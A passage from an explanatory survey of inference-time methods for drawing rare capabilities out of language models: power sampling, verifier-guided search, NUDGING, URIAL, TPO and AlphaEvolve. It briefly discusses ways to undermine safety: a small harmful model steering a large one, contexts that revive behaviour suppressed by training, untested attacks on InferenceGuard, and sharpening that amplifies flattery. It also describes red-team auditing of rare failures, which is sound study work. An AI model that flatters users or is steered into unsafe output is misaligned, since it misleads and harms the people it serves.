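Talwar and colleagues then tested whether the power distribution is a good target. They fine-tuned each model towards it, raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4, with the base model's log-probability as the only reward. This gave the best results in the study for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including 41.0% on GPQA against 35.9% for ordinary sampling. But it did worse than Power-SMC for Phi on MATH500, and the pretrained-only Qwen model collapsed into very short responses. Getting closer to the target therefore did not reliably improve accuracy.

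In the same experiment, mild sharpening at α = 1.5 surprisingly increased pass@k at large k for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, while stronger sharpening reduced it. Talwar and colleagues conclude that mild sharpening brings out reasoning that the base model has but rarely samples. This is plausible, since the reward contained no information about correct answers. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about sharpening at inference time.

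A better sampler can still make a difference. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in Karan and Du's implementation. Once the sampler accepts a revision that ends early, later revisions cannot make the text longer, so responses tend to become short. They fixed this and ran several chains at different values of α, letting neighbouring chains swap texts. The low-α chains explore more freely and can pass a promising text to the high-α chains.

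With Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, this method scored 88.0% on MATH500, compared with 83.9% for ordinary sampling, 82.2% for Karan and Du's sampler and 86.4% for GRPO. A single corrected chain with the same token budget reached 85.6%, and separate chains without swaps reached 86.0%, so the swaps appear to add about two points. Theodoropoulos and colleagues prove that their corrected sampler has the right long-run behaviour, but not that a short run gets close to the power distribution. The gain could also come from a better search for likely text.

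### Sharpening compared with a task reward

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with learning from correct answers by running the same reinforcement learning procedure with different rewards. In one condition, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer. In another, it was the base model's log-probability for the response, which pushed the model towards its most likely output. The paper also tested power sampling and beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most likely, on the models without this training. All three models tested were post-trained.

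Inference-time sharpening improved accuracy on MATH-500. Power sampling with α = 4 raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 58.3% to 65.8%. Beam search raised it to 69.2%, above the 66.9% from training on correct answers. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, power sampling raised accuracy from 38.2% to 46.3%, but training on correct answers reached 51.5%.

The results were different for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on three harder sets from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions. The table shows the percentage correct from a single response:

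| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Beam search | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Training on log-probability, best checkpoint | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Training on log-probability, final checkpoint | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Training on correct answers, final checkpoint | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

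Power sampling scored below ordinary sampling on all three sets, and beam search scored below it on two. Mittal and colleagues take this as evidence that sharpening is unreliable on hard problems. Each set has only 30 problems, though, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence.

Their full results also give a reason to suspect the sampler. At α = 1, the power distribution is the same as the base model's, so a correct sampler should match ordinary sampling. Instead, it scored 22.4%, 16.0% and 5.5% on the three sets, well below the base model each time. Raising α from 1 to 4 improved accuracy on all three. One possible cause of the low scores is the drift towards short texts that Theodoropoulos and colleagues describe. The experiment shows that this implementation performed badly on hard problems, but it is weaker evidence about the power distribution itself.

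Training with log-probability as the reward improved accuracy at first, but accuracy later collapsed while the reward kept rising. By the final checkpoint, accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen to 19.6% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 1.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Because the optimiser was still increasing the reward, the problem was the objective.

This happens because a response's probability shrinks with every token, so short responses tend to be likelier. A ten-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of only 0.5 has a probability of about 0.001, compared with about 10⁻²³ for the 500-token response in the earlier example. Long solutions can still be common under ordinary sampling because there are so many of them, like the six endings after token A. Sharpening favours responses that are individually likely, so the advantage of being numerous shrinks.

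Mittal and colleagues tested this explanation by making the model generate a fixed number of tokens during training, so that a response could not earn a higher reward by ending early. The final MATH-500 scores were 60.0% for the Qwen model and 44.5% for the Llama model. Inference-time samplers may avoid the worst of the collapse because they stop well before the optimum. A more accurate approximation of the power distribution can therefore give worse answers.

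Mild sharpening also did better when Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 towards the power distribution with α = 1.25. The model's pass@16 rose from 45.6% to 62.2% on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2025 and from 21.1% to 28.9% on HMMT 2025. This agrees with Talwar and colleagues' result at α = 1.5, though shorter responses may also have contributed by being more likely to finish within the length limit.

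### When the likely response is wrong

Sharpening helps on a question only if the correct responses tend to be likelier than the incorrect ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the exact condition. If P is the probability of a correct response at a given α, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × δ

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the current sharpened distribution. A small increase in α adds weight to responses with above-average log-probability and removes it from the others. P therefore rises if δ is positive and falls if δ is negative.

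Sharpening can raise or lower accuracy in the A and B example. If the single B response is correct, sharpening with α = 2 raises accuracy from 40% to 73%. If the six A responses are correct instead, accuracy falls from 60% to 27%. As α grows, accuracy comes to depend only on whether the single most likely response is correct.

The best α varies a lot between real questions. Xiao and colleagues tried five values on 20 MATH500 questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on one question was highest at α = 16, while another was already at 100% with α = 2. Accuracy with α = 4 throughout was on average 17 percentage points lower than with the best value for each question, though picking the best of five noisy measurements exaggerates this gap somewhat. Their method adjusts α for each question, using agreement among sampled answers as a substitute for correctness. They report consistent gains over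 a fixed α, but agreement would be misleading on a question where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

Sharpening can also make majority voting worse. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared votes among eight ordinary responses with votes after power sampling at α = 4. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by up to 18.5 points. The example with six correct A responses shows how this can happen. Under ordinary sampling, they win the vote because they all give the same answer. But sharpening acts on each text separately, and each of the six is unlikely on its own, so the wrong answer wins.

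*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) avoids this by adding up the probability of all the reasoning that leads to each final answer and then sharpening the totals. In the example, squaring the totals of 0.6 and 0.4 would raise the correct answer's share from 60% to 69%. This acts as a soft form of majority voting, so it still fails if the model's most common answer is wrong.

A model can give the correct answer a higher probability than any single wrong answer and still usually sample a wrong one, as Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharpen Without Search*, which trains a model to produce sharpened answers directly. In that situation, sharpening can bring out the correct answer without a verifier, and the gains are good evidence of latent ability. But if the model's most likely answer is a common misconception, sharpening makes the misconception more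 frequent, and using more compute for sharpening makes the problem worse. A verifier could reject the misconception however likely it was.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and science questions with checkable answers. The main exception is AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model rates general helpfulness. Power sampling improved on ordinary sampling there for all three of Karan and Du's models, although low-temperature sampling did slightly better than power sampling for Phi. None of these experiments tested honesty or conduct, and there is little reason to expect a model's most likely reply to be its most honest one. If a model usually flatters people who share bad poems, sharpening would probably make it flatter them more often.

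## Guiding generation step by step

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the model writes each step correctly half the time if all the earlier steps are correct. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so by the 3/p rule a user needs about three million attempts. With a perfect check after each step, the program can instead draw versions of that step until one passes, then move on to the next. Each step takes two draws on average, so the whole proof takes about 40, and 60 draws are enough more than 99% of the time.

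The base model wrote every step of this proof, but the complete proof is still a one-in-a-million response for that model. The Np bound doesn't apply because the program draws each step only after the earlier steps have passed the check. If each of H steps succeeds with probability q, sampling whole responses takes about 1/q^H attempts on average, while checking each step before drawing the next takes only about H/q single-step draws.

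Step-by-step checking doesn't make a rare step common, though. If 19 of the steps are easy and the last needs an idea that appears once in a million draws, the search still needs about a million draws for that step. Search can combine likely steps into a very unlikely whole, but it gets stuck at a step the model almost never writes, unless something can check that step in smaller pieces.

A perfect check is also hard to get. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step can fail to lead to a proof. To finish in 40 draws, the program needs a check that also rejects valid steps from which the model is unlikely to complete the proof.

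### Coverage of responses and of steps

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, express the difference with two numbers. Let π be the base model and π* the distribution that the search is aiming for:

- Sequence-level coverage is the largest value of π*(y)/π(y) over complete responses y.
- Action-level coverage is the largest value of the same ratio for a single next step, given the text so far. A step can be one token or a longer chunk.

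As with the coverage coefficient, a larger number means worse coverage.

In the 20-step example, the target is the base model restricted to correct proofs. This restriction doubles the probability of every correct step, so action-level coverage is 2. The ratios multiply along the proof, so sequence-level coverage is 2²⁰. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that for a response of H steps, sequence-level coverage can be 2^H or more even when action-level coverage is at most 2. Rejection sampling on complete responses takes time proportional to sequence-level coverage. Rejection sampling at each step takes time roughly proportional to H times action-level coverage, but only if the scores for partial responses are exact.

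### The value function

The exact score for a partial response is called its value. Let τ(y) be the weight that the search puts on a complete response, such as exp(r(y)/β) for the tilted distribution, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

V(text so far) = the average of τ(y) over the base model's ways of finishing the text

If τ is 1 or 0, this is the chance that the base model finishes correctly from this point.

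The rule for choosing the next step follows from two facts:

1. The target gives a complete response y the probability π(y) × τ(y) / Z. Adding this up over every response with the same beginning gives π(beginning) × V(beginning) / Z.
2. The probability of a next step is the probability of the longer beginning divided by that of the shorter one. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(step | text so far) = π(step | text so far) × V(text with the step) / V(text so far)

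The denominator is the same for every candidate step, so the program can multiply the base model's probability for each candidate by that candidate's value and rescale the results to sum to one.

For example, suppose a model starts a proof with a direct calculation 90% of the time and with induction 10% of the time. It finishes 1% of the calculations and 50% of the inductions. The weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the guided model starts with induction 85% of the time. If the values are exact at every step, a single pass produces an exact sample from the target distribution, and every proof is correct.

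Computing exact values, however, takes a great deal of computation. After one correct step of the 20-step proof, the chance of finishing is only one in 524,288, and after a wrong step it is zero. A program would have to sample hundreds of thousands of continuations to tell the two apart, so it would need little less computation than a blind search. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which steers small models towards chosen grammatical constructions, also notes that the best look-ahead function is generally intractable, so developers have to design one by hand or learn one.

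A common way to build a reward model for partial text, often called a process reward model, is to let the base model write many responses and train a network to predict, from each partial response, how the full response will turn out. If the base model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, the training data would contain almost no successes on that problem, so any useful guidance has to come from what the network learned on other problems.

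### How small errors grow

A learned value function has errors, and Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which small ones do a lot of damage.

In the perturbation example, the base model writes a string of a's, b's and c's, each equally likely, and the target is the same model restricted to strings without a c, so a correctly guided model would choose a and b equally often. Suppose the learned value is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a. The guided model then chooses a 52.4% of the time. This is hard to notice in 100 letters. In 10,000 letters, the guided model produces about 5,238 a's, while the target averages 5,000 and rarely strays from that by more than 100, so almost every guided string has more a's than the target would normally produce.

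None of these strings contains a c, though, so the error affects only which acceptable strings appear and how often. It doesn't matter to a user who wants just one acceptable string.

The result is worse in the delay example, where the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability but the target favours 1s, which should make up about 73% of the string. The learned value of each partial string is the true value of that string without its last symbol. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives the same score whether the last symbol is 0 or 1, so the guidance has no effect and the output stays at 50% 1s.

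*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) bounds how fast such errors can grow. With exact values, the value of a partial text equals the average value of its one-step continuations. If the two always agree to within a factor of 1 + ε, then after t steps the probability of any event is within 2tε of what it should be. For a text of 500 steps, this bound reaches 1 when ε is 0.1%, so it guarantees nothing for errors of that size or larger, although guidance may still work.

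They also prove that in the hardest cases, any sampler that uses such a value function needs time on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) for a text of T steps. For T = 300, that is about 190 million when ε = 0.1, but only about 2 when ε = 1/300. The values must therefore be much more consistent for long outputs than for short ones.

### Backtracking with VGB

In the delay example, the learned value does contain information about the last symbol, but it arrives one step late. A sampler that can delete text can still use it. Rohatgi and colleagues built such a sampler, called VGB, which works as follows:

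1. Start with an empty response.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to its probability under the base model times the learned value of the text with that step added.
3. Give the option of deleting the last step a weight equal to the learned value of the current text.
4. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, pick one of the options in proportion to its weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of moves. Return the response if it is complete, and start again if it isn't.

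The important change is the option to delete. The pauses in step 4 are there to make the mathematics work. In the delay example, when the sampler moves partway through a string, it deletes a final 0 about 65% of the time and a final 1 about 41% of the time. It still adds 0s and 1s equally often, but the 1s stay in the string longer.

The guarantee requires the score for complete responses to be exact and the learned value of every partial response to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. VGB then gets as close to the target distribution as the user likes, in a number of moves that grows roughly with H². It often stops on an incomplete response, so it may need about H restarts, which brings the total to roughly H³. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 8,000 moves for 20 steps, far more than the 40 draws with a perfect check but far fewer than a million complete attempts. A known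 refinement reduces the total to roughly H².

This doesn't contradict Zhu and Lu's lower bound, because they limit only the mismatch from one step to the next. Mismatches of 10% can multiply to a factor of more than a trillion over 300 steps, and VGB's guarantee assumes that they have not built up in this way. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for value functions that are accurate only on average. In that case, VGB gives most of the target's responses a reasonable share of probability, and best-of-N can then pick among them.

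The experiments are small, and most of them measure how closely the output matches the target distribution. In one, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on balanced strings of brackets, in which round brackets were uncommon. They then asked it to complete a string that began with 16 round brackets. They compared VGB with two methods that choose among several candidate chunks at a time, trying many chunk sizes and numbers of candidates. No setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

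In another experiment, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model that had only been pretrained, wrote test cases for a Python function. Both VGB and ordinary step-by-step guidance had access to an exact final check. VGB matched the correct spread of test-case lengths better, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2 for ordinary guidance, but the two methods were about equal on the types of object used and the share of distinct test cases.

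The same model also had to write 32-token English sentences without the letter "e". The usual method blocks any token that contains an "e", which can lead the model into a phrase with no natural ending. VGB can back out of such a phrase, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent, even though Rohatgi and colleagues used a simple formula instead of a trained value function. They say that getting VGB's benefits mostly requires extra computation. The results support the claim that backtracking corrects biased guidance, but the experiments don't test whether it finds solutions to hard problems that other searches miss.

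### Matching the target or finding one answer

Particle filtering, the method behind Power-SMC, can also use learned values to decide which partial responses, or particles, to copy. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that the distance between its output distribution and the target distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N particles, provided action-level coverage is good and the learned values are accurate on average. They also prove that any such method without look-ahead needs more particles as the text gets longer, even if every value is within a constant factor of the truth.

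They then tested it on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. With 32 particles, the method did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. Both methods used the same reward model to choose the final answer, so the gain came from also using that model during generation.

Less accurate values often led to more correct answers. On ten of the problems, Golowich and colleagues made the reward model's scores more or less extreme and compared the results. More extreme scores often moved the search further from the target distribution but raised accuracy. They suspect that such scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, but also remove some correct ones. This fits the perturbation example, where every biased string was still acceptable. Theorems about matching a distribution may therefore overstate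 the difficulty for a user who needs only one correct answer.

### When a second model writes some of the words

In this MATH500 test, the smaller base model wrote every token, but a larger model judged its text, so some of the information in the final answers came from outside the base model. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) goes further and lets a second model write some of the words. The base models are large and only pretrained, while the second model is small and "aligned", which here mainly means trained to follow instructions.

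The method, also called NUDGING, is based on where pretrained and aligned models disagree. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the pretrained Llama-2-70b disagreed with its aligned version at over 90% of the positions where the pretrained model's top token had a probability below 0.1. In NUDGING, the large pretrained model therefore writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small aligned model then adds one word, and the large model continues. The small model also determines when the answer is finished.

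The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on a task that requires joining the last letters of several words. The large and small models have 70 and 7 billion parameters for Llama-2, 27 and 2 billion for Gemma-2, and 7 and 1 billion for OLMo.

| | GSM8K, Llama-2 | GSM8K, Gemma-2 | GSM8K, OLMo | Last letters, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained-only model | 10.0 | 6.7 | 18.8 | 6.7 |
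| Small aligned model | 25.5 | 63.8 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| NUDGING | 46.2 | 74.6 | 24.2 | 86.0 |
| Large aligned model | 48.5 | 85.4 | 14.1 | 82.0 |

The last column is the most striking, because neither model could do the task alone under the same prompt. In most cases, the small model supplied only about 10% of the final tokens, mostly formatting markers such as "Great" or "1." and linking words such as "In" or "Here". The large model wrote most of the facts and reasoning. In one example, Llama-2-70b immediately gave a wrong answer to a question about slices of apple. When the small model opened with "Great," the large model worked through the steps and got it right.

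Using a larger aligned model for the nudges made little difference, but using a larger base model helped a lot. This is good evidence that the pretrained models already had much of the ability. Their low scores also make them look less capable than they are. Fei and colleagues took the last number in each response as the answer to a maths problem, and their examples show the pretrained model answering the question and then starting a new one. Some of the gain on GSM8K therefore probably comes from stopping after the first answer.

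Even so, the share of tokens that the second model writes is a poor measure of its influence, because a linking word can matter a great deal. Words like "So, let's" make the large model work step by step, and the first words of a refusal can determine the rest of a reply. NUDGING made the pretrained models' responses safer, but Fei and colleagues warn that someone could use a small harmful model to make a large one's responses less safe.

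### InferenceGuard and "almost sure" safety

Search can also guide generation directly towards safety. InferenceGuard, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, gives each response a safety budget. A separate model scores the text for harm as it grows, and each score is subtracted from the budget. The search extends several partial responses at once and keeps the best. A small network can help by using the base model's internal states to predict which partial responses will finish within budget. If the search finds no safe continuation, it blocks the tokens it has already tried at those positions, which pushes it towards text the base model would otherwise rarely write.

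The theorem behind the method assigns an infinite cost to going over budget, so a policy with any chance of doing so has an infinite average cost. An optimal policy with a finite average cost must therefore stay within budget with probability one, which is what "almost surely" means.

The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, which means that some response to the prompt must fall within the budget. As with the strong form of the claim, this condition is easy to meet in principle, but the search may run out of samples if the base model almost never writes a safe response. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover how many samples it takes to find one.

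The guarantee also applies to the optimal policy, not to a limited search with a learned predictor. In tests on safety prompts, InferenceGuard kept 100% of responses within budget for Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training, but only 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which has not. Ji and colleagues measured these rates with the same cost model that defined the budget, so any harm it missed would count as safe. They leave deliberate attempts to break the safeguards to future work.

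### Tilting tokens to find rare failures

Auditors can use guidance in the opposite direction, to find harmful behaviour that a model shows too rarely for ordinary testing to catch. The tool BLOOM-WILT computes next-token probabilities twice with the same weights, once for the ordinary conversation and once for the same conversation with an added instruction to show the behaviour and a short opening phrase. It then shifts the first set of probabilities towards the second, normally excluding tokens to which the unmodified model gives too low a probability. The resulting transcripts can look like what the model would have written unprompted.

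Small tilts compound in the same way as the steps of the 20-step proof. If the tool doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens in a reply, that reply becomes about a million times more likely than under the unmodified model. A transcript found this way gives developers a failure to study and train against, but they would still have to estimate the behaviour's rate under the unmodified model to learn how often users would see it.

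## Changing the prompt with examples, feedback and earlier attempts

Most of the methods so far sample responses to one fixed prompt. A search can also change the prompt. A response that is very unlikely given the question alone may be likely once the prompt also contains examples, criticism or an earlier attempt.

Suppose a museum wants catalogue entries in its own house format, with the material first, then the date, the past owners and one sentence of description. A pretrained-only model given just a request to describe a vase might use that format once in 10,000 attempts. With three finished entries for other objects at the top of the prompt, it might use it half the time. For a 95% chance of at least one entry in that format, the user needs about 30,000 samples without the examples and five with them.

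A simple calculation shows how three examples can have such a large effect. Suppose one in 10,000 catalogues in the training text used this format, so the odds in its favour start at 1 to 9,999. If each example is 22 times as likely to appear in a catalogue of this kind as in any other, three examples multiply the odds by 22³, or 10,648, so the odds become roughly even. Real models follow this arithmetic only loosely, but it explains why examples can achieve so much more than extra samples. Each example multiplies the odds, while each extra sample adds only a little to the chance of success.

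The museum's staff supplied the format here, and the model copied it. But the examples contain nothing about the vase, so any details about it that weren't in the request came from the model. At the other extreme, a user could paste a finished entry for the vase into the prompt and ask for a copy. The model would nearly always produce one, but we would learn nothing about what it could write without help.

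Trying the same prompt on many unrelated questions helps show whether the content of the answers comes from the prompt or the model. Three examples can't contain the answers to a thousand unrelated questions, so if adding them improves most of the answers, most of the content must have come from the model.

### Three examples in place of tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, 2023) ran this kind of test with a method called URIAL. It puts the same 1,011 tokens before every question: a description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three example questions and answers. The answers open by restating the question in a friendly way, continue with a detailed list where one fits, and end with a short summary. One answer responds to a request for help torturing a friend by explaining why this is wrong and suggesting something better.

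Pretrained-only models answered 1,000 requests using this prompt. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 800 ordinary requests for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 harmful ones for safety. The table compares each model's average score, on a scale of 1 to 5, with that of the version tuned by its developer.

| Model | Pretrained only, plain prompt | Pretrained only, URIAL | Tuned version |
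|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt did better than tuning for the two stronger models and worse for the weakest. A different set of three examples gave Mistral-7B almost the same score, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of examples.

The style of the examples strongly affected the scores. Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written examples, and 3.72 with examples that a program picked for their similarity to each question. Lin and colleagues had modelled URIAL's answers on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which also did the scoring and may have given higher scores to a style close to their own. Human comparisons agreed with the automatic ones 87.8% of the time, which makes such a bias less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

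URIAL also raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and a version with eight examples raised it to 4.97, close to the tuned model's 5.00. Context can also make a model less safe. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves, under certain assumptions, that if training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, some context can make it likely again.

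Lin and colleagues also checked how the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B ranked each token in the tuned version's answers, given the tokens before it. The pretrained model ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models differed mostly on words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember".

At each position, the pretrained model was given the tuned model's text up to that point, so we can't conclude from these figures that it would write a similar answer on its own. Even with that context, about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer would not have been its first choice. The NUDGING experiments showed that a few such words can determine the rest of the answer.

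### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023 after getting good results from fine-tuning a large model on only 1,000 examples. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. If this is right, the pretrained model already has much of what people value in a chat assistant, and a good prompt can bring it out.

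Even Lin and colleagues did not claim this for every task. They note that open models, including those using URIAL, remained weak at coding and mathematics, and that these tasks and agent work may still need tuning.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used a stricter test. It counted knowledge as superficial only if changing a model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token, was enough to bring it out. Changing this layer made pretrained models safer and less toxic, but they still did worse than fully aligned models on grade-school maths and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

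Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there is no reason to look only at the last layer. They propose to measure how much information somebody has to add to a model before it does a task well:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given access to the model's weights θ

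The hypothesis is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program when it can use a pretrained model. No one can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured their lengths, which gives upper bounds. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained examples for training the model before use, and others contained a small set of extra weights.

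With an empty prompt, the pretrained-only versions of three open models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the program could hold at most about one digit per problem and can't have supplied the solutions.

A control with untrained weights supports the same conclusion. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues used their methods on a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B, the best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. But some of the gain over an empty prompt probably came from format, because pretrained models often repeat a question or invent new ones instead of answering, as Lin and colleagues observed.

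Prompts were the best method only for very short programs, where they brought modest gains. Higher scores required training examples or new weights, and the gains from longer programs shrank quickly. For Olmo3-32B, a 545-byte program reached 72.2% accuracy and one about 275 times as long reached 78.4%. Even the largest programs did not do much better.

The smallest model, SmolLM3, scored 82.8% after full post-training, while the best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from its pretrained version with any of these programs was 58.4%. Post-training had included GSM8K's training problems, and a better program for the pretrained version may exist. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a clever prompt could replace post-training in mathematics. The hypothesis is much better supported for manner, format and refusals.

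### Turning scores into criticism

URIAL's prompt is the same for every question. In Test-Time Preference Optimization, or TPO, the model writes a new prompt for each question by criticising its own attempts. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, describe the steps as follows:

1. Sample five responses to the user's question and score each one with a reward model.
2. Show the model the best and worst responses, and ask it to explain the strengths of one and the weaknesses of the other.
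3. Ask the model to turn this criticism into instructions for improvement.
4. Sample five new responses using those instructions, score them and add them to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, always with the best and worst responses found so far, then return the response with the highest score.

In one example, a user asks how to get water in the desert. In the criticism, the best response is praised for covering several methods and the worst is called too simple. The instructions are then to add more examples and the limits of each method, and the next responses include both.

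The table gives results, in per cent, after two rounds. All three models were post-trained, but Llama-3.1-70B-SFT had learned only from example answers, not from preferences. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, is a set of user requests, and another model judges the answers to them.

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 44.1 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 61.8 |
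| With TPO | 69.7 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 59.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 66.4 |
| With TPO | 69.5 | 48.5 | 39.1 | 71.6 |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct (22B) | 53.8 | 38.5 | 45.7 | 57.6 |
| With TPO | 72.2 | 60.5 | 53.4 | 62.2 |

With TPO, the SFT model overtook the ordinary Instruct model on every measure except the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Its raw win rate on that benchmark rose by almost 24 points but its length-adjusted rate rose by only about five, so much of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. Length is less likely to explain the improvement in mathematics.

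Part of any gain comes from picking the best of 15 responses, which needs no criticism. To separate this effect from that of the criticism, Li and colleagues compared TPO with best-of-N on requests from three benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge. TPO's answers won 65.2% of the time against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60, although TPO generated only 19 texts per question, including the criticisms and instructions. Rewriting the prompt therefore seems to have helped more than drawing several times as many samples from the original one.

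The reward model supplied very little of this directly, since it only chose which responses to compare and which to return. It picks the best and worst of five responses (20 possible pairs), then the best and worst of ten (90 pairs), and finally the best of 15, which makes 20 × 90 × 15 = 27,000 possible sequences of choices. Random choices would match the reward model's once in 27,000 runs on average. So, by a version of the Np argument, if TPO returns a certain kind of response half the time, the same model with random choices would return it at least once in 54,000 runs on average.

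Such a response is latent in the model under TPO's instructions, even if it is far rarer when the model receives only the question. The bound also weakens quickly with more rounds, because each further choice multiplies the number of possible sequences.

TPO failed with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller post-trained model. On a set of preference prompts, the reward scores of its responses fell from one round of revision to the next. TPO keeps earlier responses, so a user could still get the best of the first five. Li and colleagues conclude that TPO needs a model that is already good at interpreting and carrying out written feedback. This is plausible, but one failure doesn't isolate the cause, and they didn't test a pretrained-only model. They suggest that training small models to write and use criticism might help, but the missing ability would then come from training, not search.

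Useful criticism also depended on having a bad response for comparison. When Li and colleagues had the models revise their best response without seeing a rejected one, scores rose less for the SFT model and barely rose for the preference-trained models. The first round brought the largest gain in every case.

By their estimates, training the same 70-billion-parameter model on preferences takes about as much computation as running TPO on 7,800 questions. TPO therefore takes less computation than training when it is used occasionally, but more in a busy service.

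### Evolving programs with a frozen model

TPO stops after a few rounds, but a search can also feed earlier attempts back into the prompt thousands of times. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does this with computer programs. The user provides a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, a piece of code that runs each program and scores the result. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the system then repeats a loop:

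1. Pick one program from a database of earlier attempts as the parent, along with several others for inspiration.
2. Build a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and any background the user has added.
3. Ask a language model to propose changes to the parent.
4. Apply the changes and run the evaluator on the new program.
5. Store the program and its score in the database.

The language models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and supplied most of the attempts, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which supplied occasional better ones. Both were post-trained, and their weights stayed frozen, so all the learning happened in the database.

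The choice of parent matters because always building on the current best program can trap the search. A program with a lower score may contain an idea that leads further. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, describe the usual compromise, in which high-scoring attempts are more likely to return to the prompt but low-scoring ones keep a real chance. (Their own system, TTT-Discover, also updates the model's weights during the search, which a later section covers.)

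AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples, while Novikov and colleagues say that thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. Richer prompts may explain part of the difference, but AlphaEvolve also used much stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, which takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Anyone can verify the new method by multiplying out its formulas, but its practical value is less clear. Davis (2025) points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the new method needs at least 50 real multiplications, and possibly many more, when the matrices contain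 only real numbers.

### Was the discovery latent?

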